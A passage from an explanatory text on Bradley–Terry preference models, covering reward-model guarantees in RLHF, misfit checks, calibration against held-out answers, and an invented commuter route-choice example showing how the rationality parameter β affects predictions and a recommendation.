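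They also prove that a reward model that agrees with nearly all the annotators' answers must order most pairs correctly. But this guarantee is weak, because it covers at most 60% of pairs when the model agrees with 99% of the answers, and RLHF annotators disagree with each other far too often for any model to reach that level.

If we need only the order, there is little need to worry about a uniform error in β, but errors that vary between questions still matter because they can change the order.

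If people's choices don't follow any Bradley–Terry model, training still converges to the closest one, as a Bayesian posterior does. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the closest model is the one with the smallest average KL divergence from people's real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by its share of the dataset. Asking some questions more often can therefore change the fitted ranking.

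Pukdee and colleagues tested this with two simulated datasets designed to have the same best-fitting rewards. A Bradley–Terry model could fit the first dataset but not the second. With 131,072 comparisons, the error in the learned rewards was small for both, at 0.10 for the first and 0.07 for the second on a scale from −1 to 1. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first and 6.6 for the second. More data had brought the learned rewards close to the best-fitting ones, but in the second dataset even the best-fitting rewards didn't describe the choices well.

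They suggest treating dependence between the winning and losing responses as a warning sign of such misfit, as when someone writes the winner by editing the loser. This test can raise false alarms, because winners and losers also depend on each other when a perfect Boltzmann user compares randomly chosen pairs. A response that beats a very good one is probably very good itself. Comparing predicted choice rates with real ones is a more direct check.

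### Checking a fitted model

An analyst can check the choice model by grouping answers by their predicted probability and plotting the observed choice rates against the predicted ones. If the model is right, the points lie close to the diagonal. The analyst should use only answers held out from fitting for this test, since a flexible model can match the answers it was fitted to without predicting new ones.

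In an invented dataset, a commuter has answered 90 questions about pairs of routes. The analyst fits two weights, for time and comfort, to 50 of the answers and holds back the other 40, which are about larger differences. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst finds the most probable weights at β = 0.3, 1 and 3.

| Advantage of the first route | Answers | Chose the first route | Predicted, β = 0.3 | Predicted, β = 1 | Predicted, β = 3 |
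|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes faster | 10 | 80% | 55% | 71% | 79% |
| One point more comfortable | 40 | 75% | 62% | 73% | 75% |
| Twenty minutes faster (held back) | 20 | 85% | 61% | 86% | 93% |
| Three points more comfortable (held back) | 20 | 90% | 81% | 95% | 96% |

At β = 0.3, all the predictions are too low, because the prior keeps βw too small. At β = 3, the model matches the answers it was fitted to but is too confident about the held-back ones. The average log loss on the held-back answers is 0.46 at β = 0.3, 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.41 at β = 3. Predicting 50% for every answer would give 0.69, and predicting the observed rates exactly would give 0.37.

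β = 1 therefore predicts best, but its lead over β = 3 is small. The 40 answers favour it by odds of only about 3 to 1. This comparison also tests β and the prior together, so it doesn't measure how careful the commuter is.

The last row might reflect slips, since the commuter made two mistakes where the model with β = 1 predicts an average of one. But even if the model were correct, at least two mistakes would occur 27% of the time, so the analyst needs more answers to easy questions before adding a random-answer term. The cycle test can reveal other kinds of misfit if the questions form closed loops. Neither check can detect a bias that acts like an extra reward.

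The analyst should then check whether β affects the decision. Suppose the program must recommend either a route that is ten minutes faster or one that is a point more comfortable. The fitted models predict that the commuter would choose the comfortable route 56% of the time at β = 0.3, 52% at β = 1 and 45% at β = 3. The recommendation changes between β = 1 and β = 3 because the analyst has only 10 answers about time, so the prior shrinks the time weight more than the comfort weight, and a low β makes this difference larger.

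To settle this, the analyst asks the commuter to compare routes with exactly these differences 20 times, because estimating β more precisely would be slow. The commuter picks the comfortable route 14 times. When the analyst adds these answers to the original 50 and refits the model, the predictions are 61%, 64% and 64%, so the program can now recommend the comfortable route at all three values of β.
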